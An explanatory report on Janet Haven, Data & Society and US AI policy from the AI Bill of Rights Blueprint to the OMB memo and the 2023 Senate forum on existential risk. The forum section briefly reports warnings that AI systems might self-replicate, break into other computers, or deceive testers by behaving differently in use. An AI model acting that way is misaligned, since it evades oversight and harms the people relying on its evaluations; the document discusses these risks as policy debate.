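# Janet Haven, Data &amp; Society and US AI policy

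## Data &amp; Society, Janet Haven and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, to 2022

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute in New York that studies how AI, automation and other data-driven technologies affect people and institutions. The technology scholar danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013. Janet Haven has been its executive director since September 2017. Under Haven, the institute began to take part regularly in US debates on AI policy. Its staff advised Congress and federal agencies, and Haven sat from 2022 to 2025 on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal committee of outside experts, where she dissented from her colleagues. After federal policy changed in 2025, the institute turned towards public education, under the name AI Civics.

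Haven argues for a rights-based approach to AI, in which policy starts from people's civil and human rights and sets out the requirements a system must meet before anyone may use it. In October 2022 the White House set out such an approach in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Haven welcomed the Blueprint, and much of her later policy work draws on it.

### Funding and independence

Microsoft made the founding gift to the institute in 2013 and its last grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). boyd had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009 and kept that post while she led the institute's board. She stepped down as board president in October 2022, when the board chose Charlton McIlwain of New York University to replace her (Data & Society, 2022).

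Charitable gifts pay for all of the institute's work. Since January 2020 its staff have applied a written gift acceptance policy to each prospective donor. They look at the donor's ethics, the other groups the donor supports and any conditions on the money, and they refuse funding that could cast doubt on the independence of the research. They also refuse donations from anyone whose identity the institute doesn't know, but a known donor may stay anonymous to the public. The institute publishes a list of donations above $10,000, its tax filings and its audited accounts.

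These rules are self-imposed, and because they allow donors to remain publicly anonymous, an outsider cannot necessarily check every name. The policy also came after the Microsoft grants, so it was never applied to a technology company as founding donor. InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a hostile profile that accuses the institute of promoting censorship, lists 2020 revenue of about $6.5 million and expenses of about $5.7 million, and names the Ford Foundation among the supporters.

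### Haven's career and the growth of a policy staff

Haven first worked in technology start-ups in Central Europe, where she lived for more than fifteen years. She then spent more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, a large philanthropic network, where she oversaw grants on technology, human rights and governance. She joined Data & Society in February 2016 as its first director of programs (Data & Society, *Welcoming Janet Haven*, 2016) and later became director of programs and strategy. On 12 September 2017, Data & Society (2017) announced her appointment as executive director. boyd stayed on as president and handled governance, outreach and new research opportunities. In 2024, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven*, she also served as an appointed outside expert, advising members of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

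When she was appointed, Haven spoke of "grounding the cycles of hype around these technologies with empirical evidence". The institute had no policy director at the time. Its researchers and visiting legal scholars did policy work as occasions arose, writing briefs for court cases, answering federal agencies' calls for comment, reviewing bills and organising congressional briefings on subjects such as deepfakes. In July 2020 Data & Society (2020) advertised for a first policy director to turn these separate efforts into a sustained one. The advertisement described the job as translation between researchers and policymakers "rather than, in most cases, direct advocacy".

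Brittany Smith took the post on 1 February 2021. She had spent ten years at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In her last post there, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, she ran public engagement and outside partnerships dealing with racial justice, human rights and AI policy (Data & Society, 2021). In July 2021 Ania Calderon, who had directed open-data policy for the Mexican government, became managing director, responsible for strategic planning and the institute's engagement and impact (Data & Society, 2021). By October 2022 the institute had about forty staff, and policy engagement was, like research, one of its regular functions.

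Data & Society (2023) announced in February 2023 that Brian J. Chen would be its next policy director. Chen was a lawyer who had run campaigns for app-based workers at the National Employment Law Project. He joined Serena Oduro, the senior policy analyst. Haven said that Chen would strengthen work "at the intersection of advocacy, policy, and socio-economic justice", which was less cautious than the wording of 2020. Research remained the foundation, and Chen's brief was to promote the institute's findings among officials, companies and civil society groups, with a focus on algorithmic accountability.

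### The sociotechnical view

The institute describes its research as sociotechnical, meaning that it treats an AI system as the technology together with the people, organisations and institutions around it. It says it studies how technology "interacts with social institutions and systems of power" (Data & Society, 2025).

Some software estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. An engineer can compare its past predictions with what defendants later did. A sociotechnical researcher would also want to know how judges use the score, which policing practices produced the data, and whether a defendant can contest the result. The White House's *Listening to the American People* reports that speakers at a criminal justice panel that fed into the Blueprint warned that people tend to defer to automated systems that may be inaccurate. If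 judges defer to the software, its errors can lead to time in jail. A more accurate model is only part of the remedy, and a right of appeal or better training for judges might prevent more of the harm. Policymakers therefore cannot establish that the software's use is safe or fair by testing the software alone.

### What the Blueprint contains

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. Alondra Nelson, then the office's deputy director, had set out the plan a year earlier. Her team spent the months between consulting companies, civil society groups, the public and other federal agencies.

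OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. This test depends on a system's consequences rather than its technical sophistication, so it includes a simple formula that determines who receives a government benefit but probably not a far more advanced program for sorting holiday photographs. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the *Blueprint*, who said the team chose the term "automated systems" because the meaning of "AI" could soon change.

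The five principles are as follows:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult affected communities, test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. The results may be a reason not to deploy the system, or to withdraw it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: automated systems should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects. Independent evaluators should report on this in an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of what a system does to the people, communities and environment in which it operates.
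- Data privacy: organisations should collect only the data that a specific context strictly requires, and should ask for consent in plain language. Schools, employers and landlords should not keep people under continuous surveillance.
- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out in favour of a human where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly put a mistake right.

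A technical companion takes up most of the document's 73 pages and gives concrete steps and existing examples for each principle. Venkatasubramanian explained that the team included these because it wanted to go beyond the very general statements of AI ethics that were already common.

The Blueprint had no legal force. In a long disclaimer at the front, OSTP called it "non-binding" and said it was not US government policy. Its principles created no rights enforceable in court and did not restrict any lawful activity of the police, the military or the intelligence agencies. A tenant turned down by a screening algorithm therefore gained no new claim against the landlord in October 2022 and still had to rely on existing law, such as the civil rights statutes.

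### The institute's part in it

OSTP's published records show three connections with Data & Society. The institute submitted one of the 130 responses to a request for information on biometric technologies, which identify people or draw inferences about them from features such as the face or voice. It is also listed among the organisations that met OSTP officials, though the list does not separate meetings about the Blueprint from those that supplied general context. An endnote on impact assessments cites four proposals for designing them, including *Assembling Accountability*, a June 2021 report for the institute by Emanuel Moss and four colleagues. The others came from the Brookings Institution, the AI Now Institute and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst.

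Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, also links Data & Society to the Blueprint. She worked on it as assistant director for data and democracy at OSTP, and she signed the text that launched it, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022). By its first anniversary in October 2023, she was a senior policy fellow at Data & Society, according to the institute's programme for the anniversary event, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Data & Society, 2023). She may have had ties to the institute before she entered government, since an undated biography, the Social Science Research Council's *Sorelle Friedler*, describes her as an affiliate and does not mention the White House.

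The institute was one of many contributors, and its research appears in the text in at least one place. Nothing in these records suggests that it drafted any of the principles. Haven also pointed out that the institute had urged OSTP to pay attention to harms to whole communities, which the Blueprint does. But the consultation was wide, and other groups may have asked for the same thing.

### Haven's response and the objection about enforcement

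In *How to Read the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published the day the Blueprint was released, Haven (2022) praised the document but noted that it was "not enforceable in its current form". She saw its value as a "national values statement" that could guide law and practice. She preferred its language of rights, which have a long legal tradition, to that of trust, ethics or responsibility, which she considered more open to interpretation.

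She also distinguished transparency, which lets people find out when and how an organisation has used a system, from accountability, which gives them a chance to obtain redress and have the system changed. Haven valued the Blueprint because it called for both.

Two weeks later the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022) included Haven among the Blueprint's supporters. Officials quoted her description of it as "a call to action" but omitted her next sentence, in which she asked for AI governance with the power of law. The page also includes endorsements from two software trade associations. Support for a voluntary document evidently extended to industry, but it is little evidence of who would have supported binding rules.

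Critics at the time objected that the Blueprint was unenforceable. Haven replied in an opinion article that same month, *AI Bill of Rights*, that they had overlooked a large shift in official thinking, away from self-policing by industry. She added that the articles of the original US Bill of Rights were not enforceable either when first drafted. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those articles went to the states for ratification, which made them law, and there was no such process for an OSTP white paper. Haven did concede that the Blueprint had "notable voids" on law enforcement and defence, and that it gave too little specific protection to workers, particularly those in low-wage jobs under algorithmic management.

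Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher whom Hendrix interviewed alongside Venkatasubramanian, reached a similar judgement. He sympathised with people who were tired of AI principles, but thought a detailed statement from the White House was different in kind. A late Trump-era executive order had required a broad registry of the government's uses of AI, but Engler complained that the result was "really quite underwhelming". Without a good registry, the public could not tell where the principles ought to apply.

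Engler also gave an example of a gap that principles alone cannot close. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, could act against an employer that used HireVue's hiring software, but not against HireVue itself. Closing that gap might take an executive order or a new statute. Venkatasubramanian noted that the Department of Labor can partly get around it by setting hiring conditions for companies with federal contracts.

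### The National AI Advisory Committee

When the Blueprint came out, Haven already had a formal route to the executive branch through NAIAC, which Congress had provided for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NAIAC advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office on subjects including US competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the workforce, and the management and funding of the federal AI initiative. It can make recommendations but cannot issue rules. The Act also calls for a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement to cover bias, data security, privacy, civil rights and disability rights.

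Members of the public nominated candidates, and the Secretary of Commerce appointed them. Committee members may serve two consecutive three-year terms. On 14 April 2022 Data & Society (2022) announced that Haven was among the first 27 appointees. She said she hoped to help build a policy agenda "that ensures meaningful democratic control over artificial intelligence". The committee first met on 4 May, with a public webcast.

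The U.S. Department of Commerce's membership list includes twelve people from companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and the AI developer Anthropic, and one, Victoria Espinel, from BSA, a software trade association. Seven members were academics, and the other seven, including Haven, came from nonprofits, foundations and organised labour. Nearly half of the members therefore came from the industry that any binding rules would govern.

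## Turning rights principles into rules for federal agencies, 2023–2024

Haven used her seat on NAIAC to press for the Blueprint's approach. On 24 April 2023 she and three other members published *Member Perspective*, a joint statement on the committee's first annual report. The other signatories were Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the company Vera; Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School; and Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions. The four wrote that they had urged the committee to anchor its work in a rights-based framework like the Blueprint. They called only referring to the Blueprint in the report "insufficient".

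The four wanted a national strategy that put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. They asked Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy, and called for audits and impact assessments that involve the public and give people a way to obtain redress. They criticised the committee for neglecting AI in the criminal legal system and asked for new protections for low-wage workers under algorithmic management.

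The full committee of 26 members had different priorities. NAIAC (2023) recommended 24 actions, beginning with wider use of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST had issued in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks. The committee wanted at least three federal agencies to try the framework and report within a year. It also recommended more resources for civil rights enforcement and a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would draw on both the framework and the Blueprint.

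The two sides were closer in principle than the word "insufficient" suggests. In its introduction, NAIAC listed "core beliefs" that match the Blueprint's five principles almost one for one, from safe and effective systems to human intervention. But none of the 24 actions turned those beliefs into conditions that an agency had to meet before using AI. The committee's chair and vice chair conceded the omission on criminal justice and said that the law enforcement subcommittee's members had only recently been approved.

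### The argument about risk tolerance

The same four members made up the committee's Working Group on Rights-Respecting AI, with Haven and O'Sullivan as co-chairs. The committee discussed their findings at its meeting on 12 September 2023. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the committee's own recommendation that agencies adopt the NIST framework. An agency that does so must set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept, because NIST deliberately left that decision to each organisation. NIST also advised organisations to stop developing or using systems that pose unacceptable risks, but left them to decide which risks are unacceptable.

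The working group then argued that when the federal government decides how much AI risk to tolerate, it must respect its duty to protect civil rights, which have been a core part of US citizenship since the Civil Rights Act of 1866.

Sorelle Friedler, the Blueprint co-author who later joined Data & Society, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst described the same gap in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). They pointed out that an organisation with a high risk tolerance can follow the NIST framework while doing little or nothing to manage risk. For example, a housing agency might find that its screening software wrongly rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, record the disparity as a risk, and accept it. The working group's reasoning would not allow the agency to do so. However, federal law already prohibited discrimination, and the argument doesn't settle how large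 a disparity an agency may tolerate, so much would depend on how each agency applied the limit.

The working group's paper carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the committee, and NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list, classes it as "non-decisional". In October 2023 the full committee adopted three recommendations under almost the same title. According to NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023):

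- Agencies should set their risk tolerance so that their use of AI does not violate civil rights. Where even the best available technology is too risky, an agency "may elect to not use AI at all".
- Each agency should define what algorithmic discrimination looks like in its own field, with examples and guidance for companies.
- Regulators need the technical capacity to investigate discrimination, perhaps through a specialised office within their existing civil rights offices.

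The four had persuaded their colleagues to put civil rights limits on the framework, but not to make the Blueprint the committee's foundation. The adopted text doesn't mention the Blueprint and relies instead on existing civil rights statutes and a February 2023 executive order on racial equity. Under the text, an agency "may" decline to use an AI system but has no stated duty to do so.

### How to check an AI system

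Data & Society's staff were meanwhile making similar arguments elsewhere in government. In March 2023 the institute submitted a statement for the record, a written submission printed with a congressional hearing, to the Senate, and in July it sent comments to the White House. In June it replied to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to make AI systems accountable. In Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), Serena Oduro, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf distinguished between three ways of checking a system. Software that ranks job applicants can illustrate them:

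- An audit is a study of whether a system works as claimed or as a standard, contract or other set criterion requires. An auditor might test the vendor's claim that the software gives equally qualified men and women the same rank.
- An impact assessment, which the Blueprint also called for, looks at the system's effects rather than its workings. An assessor might ask what happens to the applicants it rejects, and whether employers should rank people in this way at all.
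- A certification is an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria the body has published. An employer could decide to buy only certified software.

Data & Society argued that methods such as certification and audits each have their uses, but none can replace the others. Certification makes purchasing easier because vendors know in advance what they must achieve, but it doesn't help a community that wants to contest a system. Audits are largely technical, so a system may pass one and still do harm that the auditor had no reason to look for.

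Oduro and her colleagues emphasised public access to assessments, because a company that controls its own assessments can withhold the unfavourable ones, and people who never see an assessment cannot challenge it. They pointed to environmental law, which requires developers to publish an impact statement and allows the public to comment. They also wanted assessments early enough to affect a system's design, and further checks once it was in use.

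Data & Society also worried that developers would capture the assessment process. Companies will inevitably assess their own systems, and if they alone choose the measurements, they can leave out the harms that matter to everyone else. An outside auditor who needs a good reputation with the industry may soften a report. A regulator that deals only with developers may come to depend on them to define harm. The institute suggested alternative or pooled funding for auditors and a federal agency with the power to require public consultation and changes to harmful systems.

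NTIA had asked whether such mechanisms might unduly burden innovation and the competitiveness of US developers. Data & Society replied that poor mechanisms, limited to technical risks, could hold back trustworthy AI, and that even willing companies lacked coherent rules to follow. It did not estimate what its proposals would cost, which leaves room for a serious objection. Builders often complain that environmental review is slow, and a small software company would find a long assessment harder to afford than Google would. The objection is strongest for low-stakes products and weaker for software that helps decide who loses a public benefit, where a mistake can leave a family without income.

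### The executive order and the draft memo

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. It instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, drawing on the Blueprint and the NIST framework "where appropriate". The practices in the order, which Friedler and Selbst quote, were public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice that AI is in use, continuous monitoring, and human review and remedy for adverse decisions. Agencies must follow OMB's guidance, so parts of the non-binding Blueprint could become binding on the government, though not on private companies.

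OMB published a draft memo only two days after the order, and Friedler and Selbst infer that work on it had begun earlier. The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had as its central category "rights-impacting AI", meaning government AI that controls or meaningfully influences decisions affecting people's rights. A parallel category covered safety, with examples such as dams and electrical grids. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that agencies would have to apply the draft's safeguards from 1 August 2024.

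The institute sent its comment on 5 December, the last day for submissions. Friedler and Brian Chen, the policy director, signed it, but Haven did not. Friedler had contributed to the memo while she worked at the White House.

In Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023), Friedler and Chen supported the three main parts of OMB's draft. The first was a list of AI uses that agencies must presume to affect rights, including tenant screening, hiring and decisions about government benefits. Friedler and Chen cited research and reporting on the harms from these uses, and argued that the list would save agencies from having to prove known dangers again. They also backed the draft's minimum practices and its ban on agencies using systems that fail them, and urged OMB above all to keep the ban.

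Friedler and Chen doubted that agencies would identify all their AI without firmer instructions. The Department of Justice had reported only four uses in its public inventory, leaving out facial recognition services and PATTERN, a risk assessment tool the department had developed for federal prisoners. Friedler and Chen suspected that some agencies didn't count simpler statistical models as AI, and asked OMB to make clear that agencies must include them.

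### A detention risk score under the draft

Suppose an immigration agency uses software to score how likely each person it arrests is to abscond, and an officer sees the score before deciding whether to detain the person. Under the draft, the agency would first have to establish whether the software is AI. A statistical model trained on past cases would count, however simple, but a points formula that officials had written by hand might not. When OMB finished the memo, it declined to add automated decision systems as a category to its definition of AI, because some of them don't use AI. The Blueprint's wider term, "automated systems", would have covered both the model and the formula.

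The agency would next check OMB's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, which included "deciding immigration, asylum, or detention status". A lawyer for the agency could argue that the software only produces a score and an officer decides. Friedler and Chen therefore asked OMB to replace "deciding" with "deciding or providing risk assessments related to", which would require the agency to treat the score as rights-impacting too.

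The proposed change was useful but fairly small. The draft's list already covered AI that meaningfully influences a listed decision, and a later phrase in the same item covered risk assessments of people who had entered the country. The new wording would mainly have made it harder for agencies to claim that such tools were not covered. Friedler and Chen proposed similar changes for pretrial detention and child welfare, where officials also use scores to inform their decisions.

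Once the score was on the list, the agency would have to complete an impact assessment, test the software in realistic conditions, check for discrimination and consult affected groups. If the agency found that the score exaggerated the risk for people of one national origin and could not correct this, it would have to stop using the software.

The agency's chief AI officer could still waive a practice that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with crowded detention centres might well invoke the second ground. Data & Society wanted OMB to prohibit waivers for six practices, including the impact assessment, real-world testing and monitoring for discrimination. It also wanted a separate justification for each practice waived.

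### What OMB kept and refused

OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 under the same title as the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On the same day, it explained its response to 208 written submissions in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The outcome on the institute's main requests was mixed.

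| What Data & Society asked for | What OMB decided |
|---|---|
| Keep the list of presumed uses, with clearer coverage of risk assessments | Kept the list, but added some uses, removed others and adjusted the wording |
| Keep the rule against using systems that fail the minimum practices | Kept it, from 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to one year |
| Put six core practices beyond waiver | Left officers free to waive any practice, but required a yearly certification and a public summary of each waiver |
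| Make public consultation a firmer duty | Left it to agencies to consult "where appropriate" |
| Add limits on data collection | Did not make privacy protection a focus of the memo |
| Apply the practices to federal grants | Encouraged agencies to consider this, without requiring it |

Other commenters complained that the definitions would catch innocuous uses or that the duty to notify people was too burdensome, and one doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI. OMB replied that two recent statutes and its longstanding powers over government information technology gave it that authority. It also rejected a single detailed standard for notice, saying that government decisions vary too much.

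On privacy, Friedler and Selbst offer an explanation they call anecdotal: some officials think the Privacy Act of 1974 is already sufficient, which makes new rules hard to justify inside government.

The final memo also left agencies some room to argue about the detention score. OMB told them to consider whether an AI output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. An agency could claim that its officers rely mainly on a person's file and treat the score as secondary. For a use on the list, the agency's own chief AI officer would make the first judgement on such a claim, but would have to support it with a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

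The similarities between the comment and the memo are poor evidence of the institute's influence. Most of what Friedler and Chen praised was already in the draft, and other organisations were also asking for changes. *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites comments by several of them alongside Data & Society's. The evidence of the Blueprint's influence is firmer. Friedler and Selbst compared the texts and found whole sentences in common in the passages on real-world testing, and nearly the same definitions of scope. Friedler worked on both documents, so she had inside knowledge of how they were connected but also an interest in showing that the Blueprint had mattered.

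### Responses to the final memo

Civil liberties groups thought OMB had left too many exceptions. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, welcomed the safeguards but warned that agencies had wide discretion to waive them or opt out. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information and to the lack of protection against abuses by state agencies, even those that receive federal money. NAIAC had already recommended in February 2024 that the government narrow the law enforcement exception to its public inventory of AI uses, according to NIST's list. The memo did not cover national security systems. Some commenters feared that agencies would use this exclusion to shield immigration and policing tools, but OMB said the executive order required the exclusion.

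Haven was more hopeful. The day after the memo came out, she wrote in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed* (2024) that people concerned about AI's effects should feel "cautiously optimistic". The government had set enforceable rules for its own use of AI, and she thought Congress should follow its example. She also read the memo as support for the sociotechnical view, because it required agencies to judge systems in the setting where they use them and to consult the people affected.

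Each agency's chief AI officer had to both promote AI and enforce the safeguards. Haven called the officers' discretion "perhaps the weakest part of the policy" if an officer did not care about rights and safety. She asked for independent monitoring of how agencies carried out the memo, and for research into whether the new procedures protected anyone. Public summaries of waivers would help, since outsiders could see which safeguards an agency had set aside and why.

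The memo was also limited in reach because OMB could influence companies through government purchases but could not regulate what they sold to everyone else. Haven argued that Congress had to legislate to do that, though she thought it unlikely to do so in an election year. A statute would also have been harder to undo than the memo, which OMB replaced under the next administration in April 2025, four months after the safeguards took effect.

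## The dispute over existential risk and the meaning of AI safety, 2023–2024

On 6 December 2023, the day after Data & Society sent OMB its comment on the draft memo, Haven took part in a US Senate discussion of whether AI could lead to catastrophe. Several other participants wanted Congress to act on existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, civilisation-wide catastrophe. Haven argued that Congress should first address the harms AI was already causing, and that rules against those harms would also prepare the country for new ones.

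The event was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Axios (2023) described the forums as closed-door sessions. According to a later US Senate policy roadmap, the senators meant them to complement committee hearings and moderated while experts challenged one another. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions.

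*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists fifteen invited participants, including researchers, executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an investor. Their written statements, of up to five pages, are the main public evidence of their positions. Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panellists had taken a calm approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

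Haven does not appear to have testified at a congressional hearing. Her colleagues Alice Marwick and Brian Chen wrote a statement for the record for a 2025 House hearing on the federal government's use of AI. Data & Society's *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee* summarises it.

### The argument about evidence

In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) called hypothetical AI threats "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". She accepted that a doomsday scenario was "important to take into account", but saw it as one of many risks of advanced technology and didn't think it needed a separate kind of regulation.

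Malo Bourgon disagreed on that last point. He was chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) recalled telling the senators that "we can't just use the same playbook" for general AI systems as for earlier technology. He expected developers to build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, possibly within a few years. He thought human extinction was the most likely outcome if they did so before they knew how to control it.

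Haven's objection fairly applies to that forecast, because nobody can check it until such an AI exists, and by then a correct forecast would be of little use. But the forecast rests on smaller claims that researchers can test, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, copy itself to another computer or deceive the people examining it. Haven herself cited such work, writing that researchers had tested whether generative AI could devise new poisons and bioweapons, and so better understood how a model might threaten safety.

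She also argued that there was too little evidence of an existential threat from AI to warrant lawmakers' "undivided attention". Politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war in the twentieth century had known what nuclear weapons do to people and societies, but in her view there was no comparable evidence for AI.

Haven's comparison with nuclear weapons sets a high standard of evidence, because the clearest evidence of their danger came from the bombing of two cities. A government that waited for equivalent proof about AI would act only after a disaster. Haven wanted mandatory testing, so she was not proposing to wait, but her comparison does little to help decide how much warning should be enough.

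Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thought the lack of evidence was a reason to make developers supply it, rather than a reason for Congress to look first at other problems, as Haven had argued. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, conceded that confidence must be limited about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but he thought catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and severe enough to justify precautions. He proposed requiring developers to show that potentially catastrophic systems are safe before fully training and deploying them, much as a drug company must do with a new medicine.

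Few of her opponents had asked for attention to existential risk alone. Bengio's statement also covered deepfake nude images of teenagers and the concentration of power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also feared human extinction, but in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) he wanted a regulatory system that could respond to present harms while adapting to greater risks. Her criticism applied better to Bourgon's recommendations, because they dealt almost entirely with advanced AI.

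Others at the forum were also sceptical. Andrew Ng, who managed an AI investment fund, complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), written for a technology policy think tank, rejected the idea that AI developers are playing God. Haven's scepticism led her to ask for legislation that would constrain AI companies.

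Haven wrote that such evidence was "currently" lacking, which left room for her view to change. Her later writing shows only indirectly whether it has. In a letter in Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), she called for technology and governance "grounded in lived reality, not hype", and linked AI governance to insecure jobs, the cost of living and climate change. These priorities are consistent with her Senate statement.

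### The case for starting with present harms

Haven pointed to research and reporting on damage that AI had already done. Her examples were lost economic opportunity for workers, heavy use of water and energy, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing, for which she cited a report of a false arrest after a facial recognition match. She added that most Americans worried about matters like hiring, health care and privacy, and that lawmakers should respond to their constituents' concerns.

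The evidence of these harms is a strong reason to act on them, but it does not settle how much attention other harms deserve. A well-documented harm may be smaller than a poorly understood one, and an opinion poll measures what people worry about rather than how likely it is. Her argument is more persuasive as a claim about what Congress could do immediately, because it already had the Blueprint, the NIST framework and existing regulators to work with, while Bourgon's plan depended on what he called "unprecedented feats of global coordination".

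### Whether the same rules would catch new dangers

Haven argued that Congress did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk, because rules against present harms would also create the means to find and control later ones. She wanted mandatory testing, evaluation and reporting, as well as impact assessments, which examine a system's effects, whereas audits check it against set criteria. She also wanted a human involved in decisions, and openness about training data so that developers could leave out material useful for chemical weapons. Finally, she said there had to be an option not to use AI that proved unsafe, ineffective or in breach of people's rights. She called this option "an irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about existential risk as well.

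Under rules like Haven's, a hospital that bought a general-purpose AI model to summarise patients' notes would test the summaries for errors, check whether they were worse for some groups of patients, and keep a doctor responsible for treatment. These checks might prevent serious harm, but they would not reveal that the same model could help someone write a computer worm, because the hospital would have no reason to look for that. Data & Society had made much the same point about audits to NTIA six months earlier.

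Someone would have to test specifically for dangerous capabilities, preferably at the developer, before the model reached any hospital. Haven's proposals allow for such tests, but her statement did not specify which capabilities to test for or what result should stop a release. Bourgon suggested that companies report their tests for dangerous capabilities to the new US AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national security emergency. Russell proposed that any system that crossed certain "red lines" would have to come off the market. These covered potentially catastrophic behavior, such as self-replication and breaking into other computers, as well as the more familiar harm of defaming real people.

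Deception is a harder problem for Haven's approach, because a test is only informative if the system behaves the same way in use. Bengio warned that an AI with undesirable goals might deceive people to pursue them, and he wanted controls to detect this. A human reviewer is a weak safeguard if the system supplies most of the information the reviewer sees. Bengio also expected competition to push organisations into handing decisions to AI, since checking its work takes time and money.

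The option not to use a system has limits too. A benefits office that rejects faulty software protects its own claimants, but one company that declines to build a dangerous model cannot stop another from doing so. Bourgon therefore wanted an international coalition, export controls and a registry of advanced AI chips. Haven's statement had no international element. Her rules could be a foundation for managing catastrophic risk, but they would need earlier, more specialised tests and some control over developers abroad.

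### Whose purposes AI should serve

The forum's title also included "alignment", which usually means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Haven accepted that alignment work could reduce unexpected or harmful behaviour, but objected that it provides no way to ask whether the intended purpose is just. A system can be perfectly aligned with a malign developer or government, or with a company's pursuit of profit at society's expense.

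For example, a health insurer might want software that rejects as many claims as the insurer can get away with. If the software does so reliably, it is aligned with the insurer's intentions, and better alignment would make patients worse off. Patients would need a way to appeal and a law that limits what the insurer may do.

Bengio similarly wrote that even if people knew how to control AI, it could be dangerous in the hands of those seeking economic, political or military dominance. He and Haven differed more in emphasis than in principle. Haven wanted the public to help choose AI's purposes, while Bengio stressed that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI follow any purpose reliably. Without a solution, advanced AI could fail to follow its purpose whether the public or a company had chosen it.

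Haven and Russell both used social media as an example but explained its harms differently. Haven described platforms that served corporate goals while damaging elections and trust in government. Russell described algorithms that were given the wrong objective, maximising clicks or engagement, and so learned to manipulate people and polarise societies. Both accounts can be true. A platform's owner may get the engagement it wanted and also polarisation it did not want, and fixing the objective would still require someone to make the owner give up some profit.

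Haven asked Congress to require developers to consult communities throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. She wrote that companies might sometimes have to put democratic input ahead of their business interests. She acknowledged that humanity has no single "best outcome", but she didn't explain who should decide when communities disagree. The proposal is easier to apply to a system with one purpose in one place, such as facial recognition in a town's schools, than to a general model that people use for millions of tasks, because it is much less clear which community should set the general model's purpose.

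In his statement, Bengio proposed a more specific mechanism for the most powerful systems: several publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories in different democracies. Their boards could include civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries. This would give outsiders a formal role, though only in a small number of laboratories.

### NAIAC's papers of October 2023

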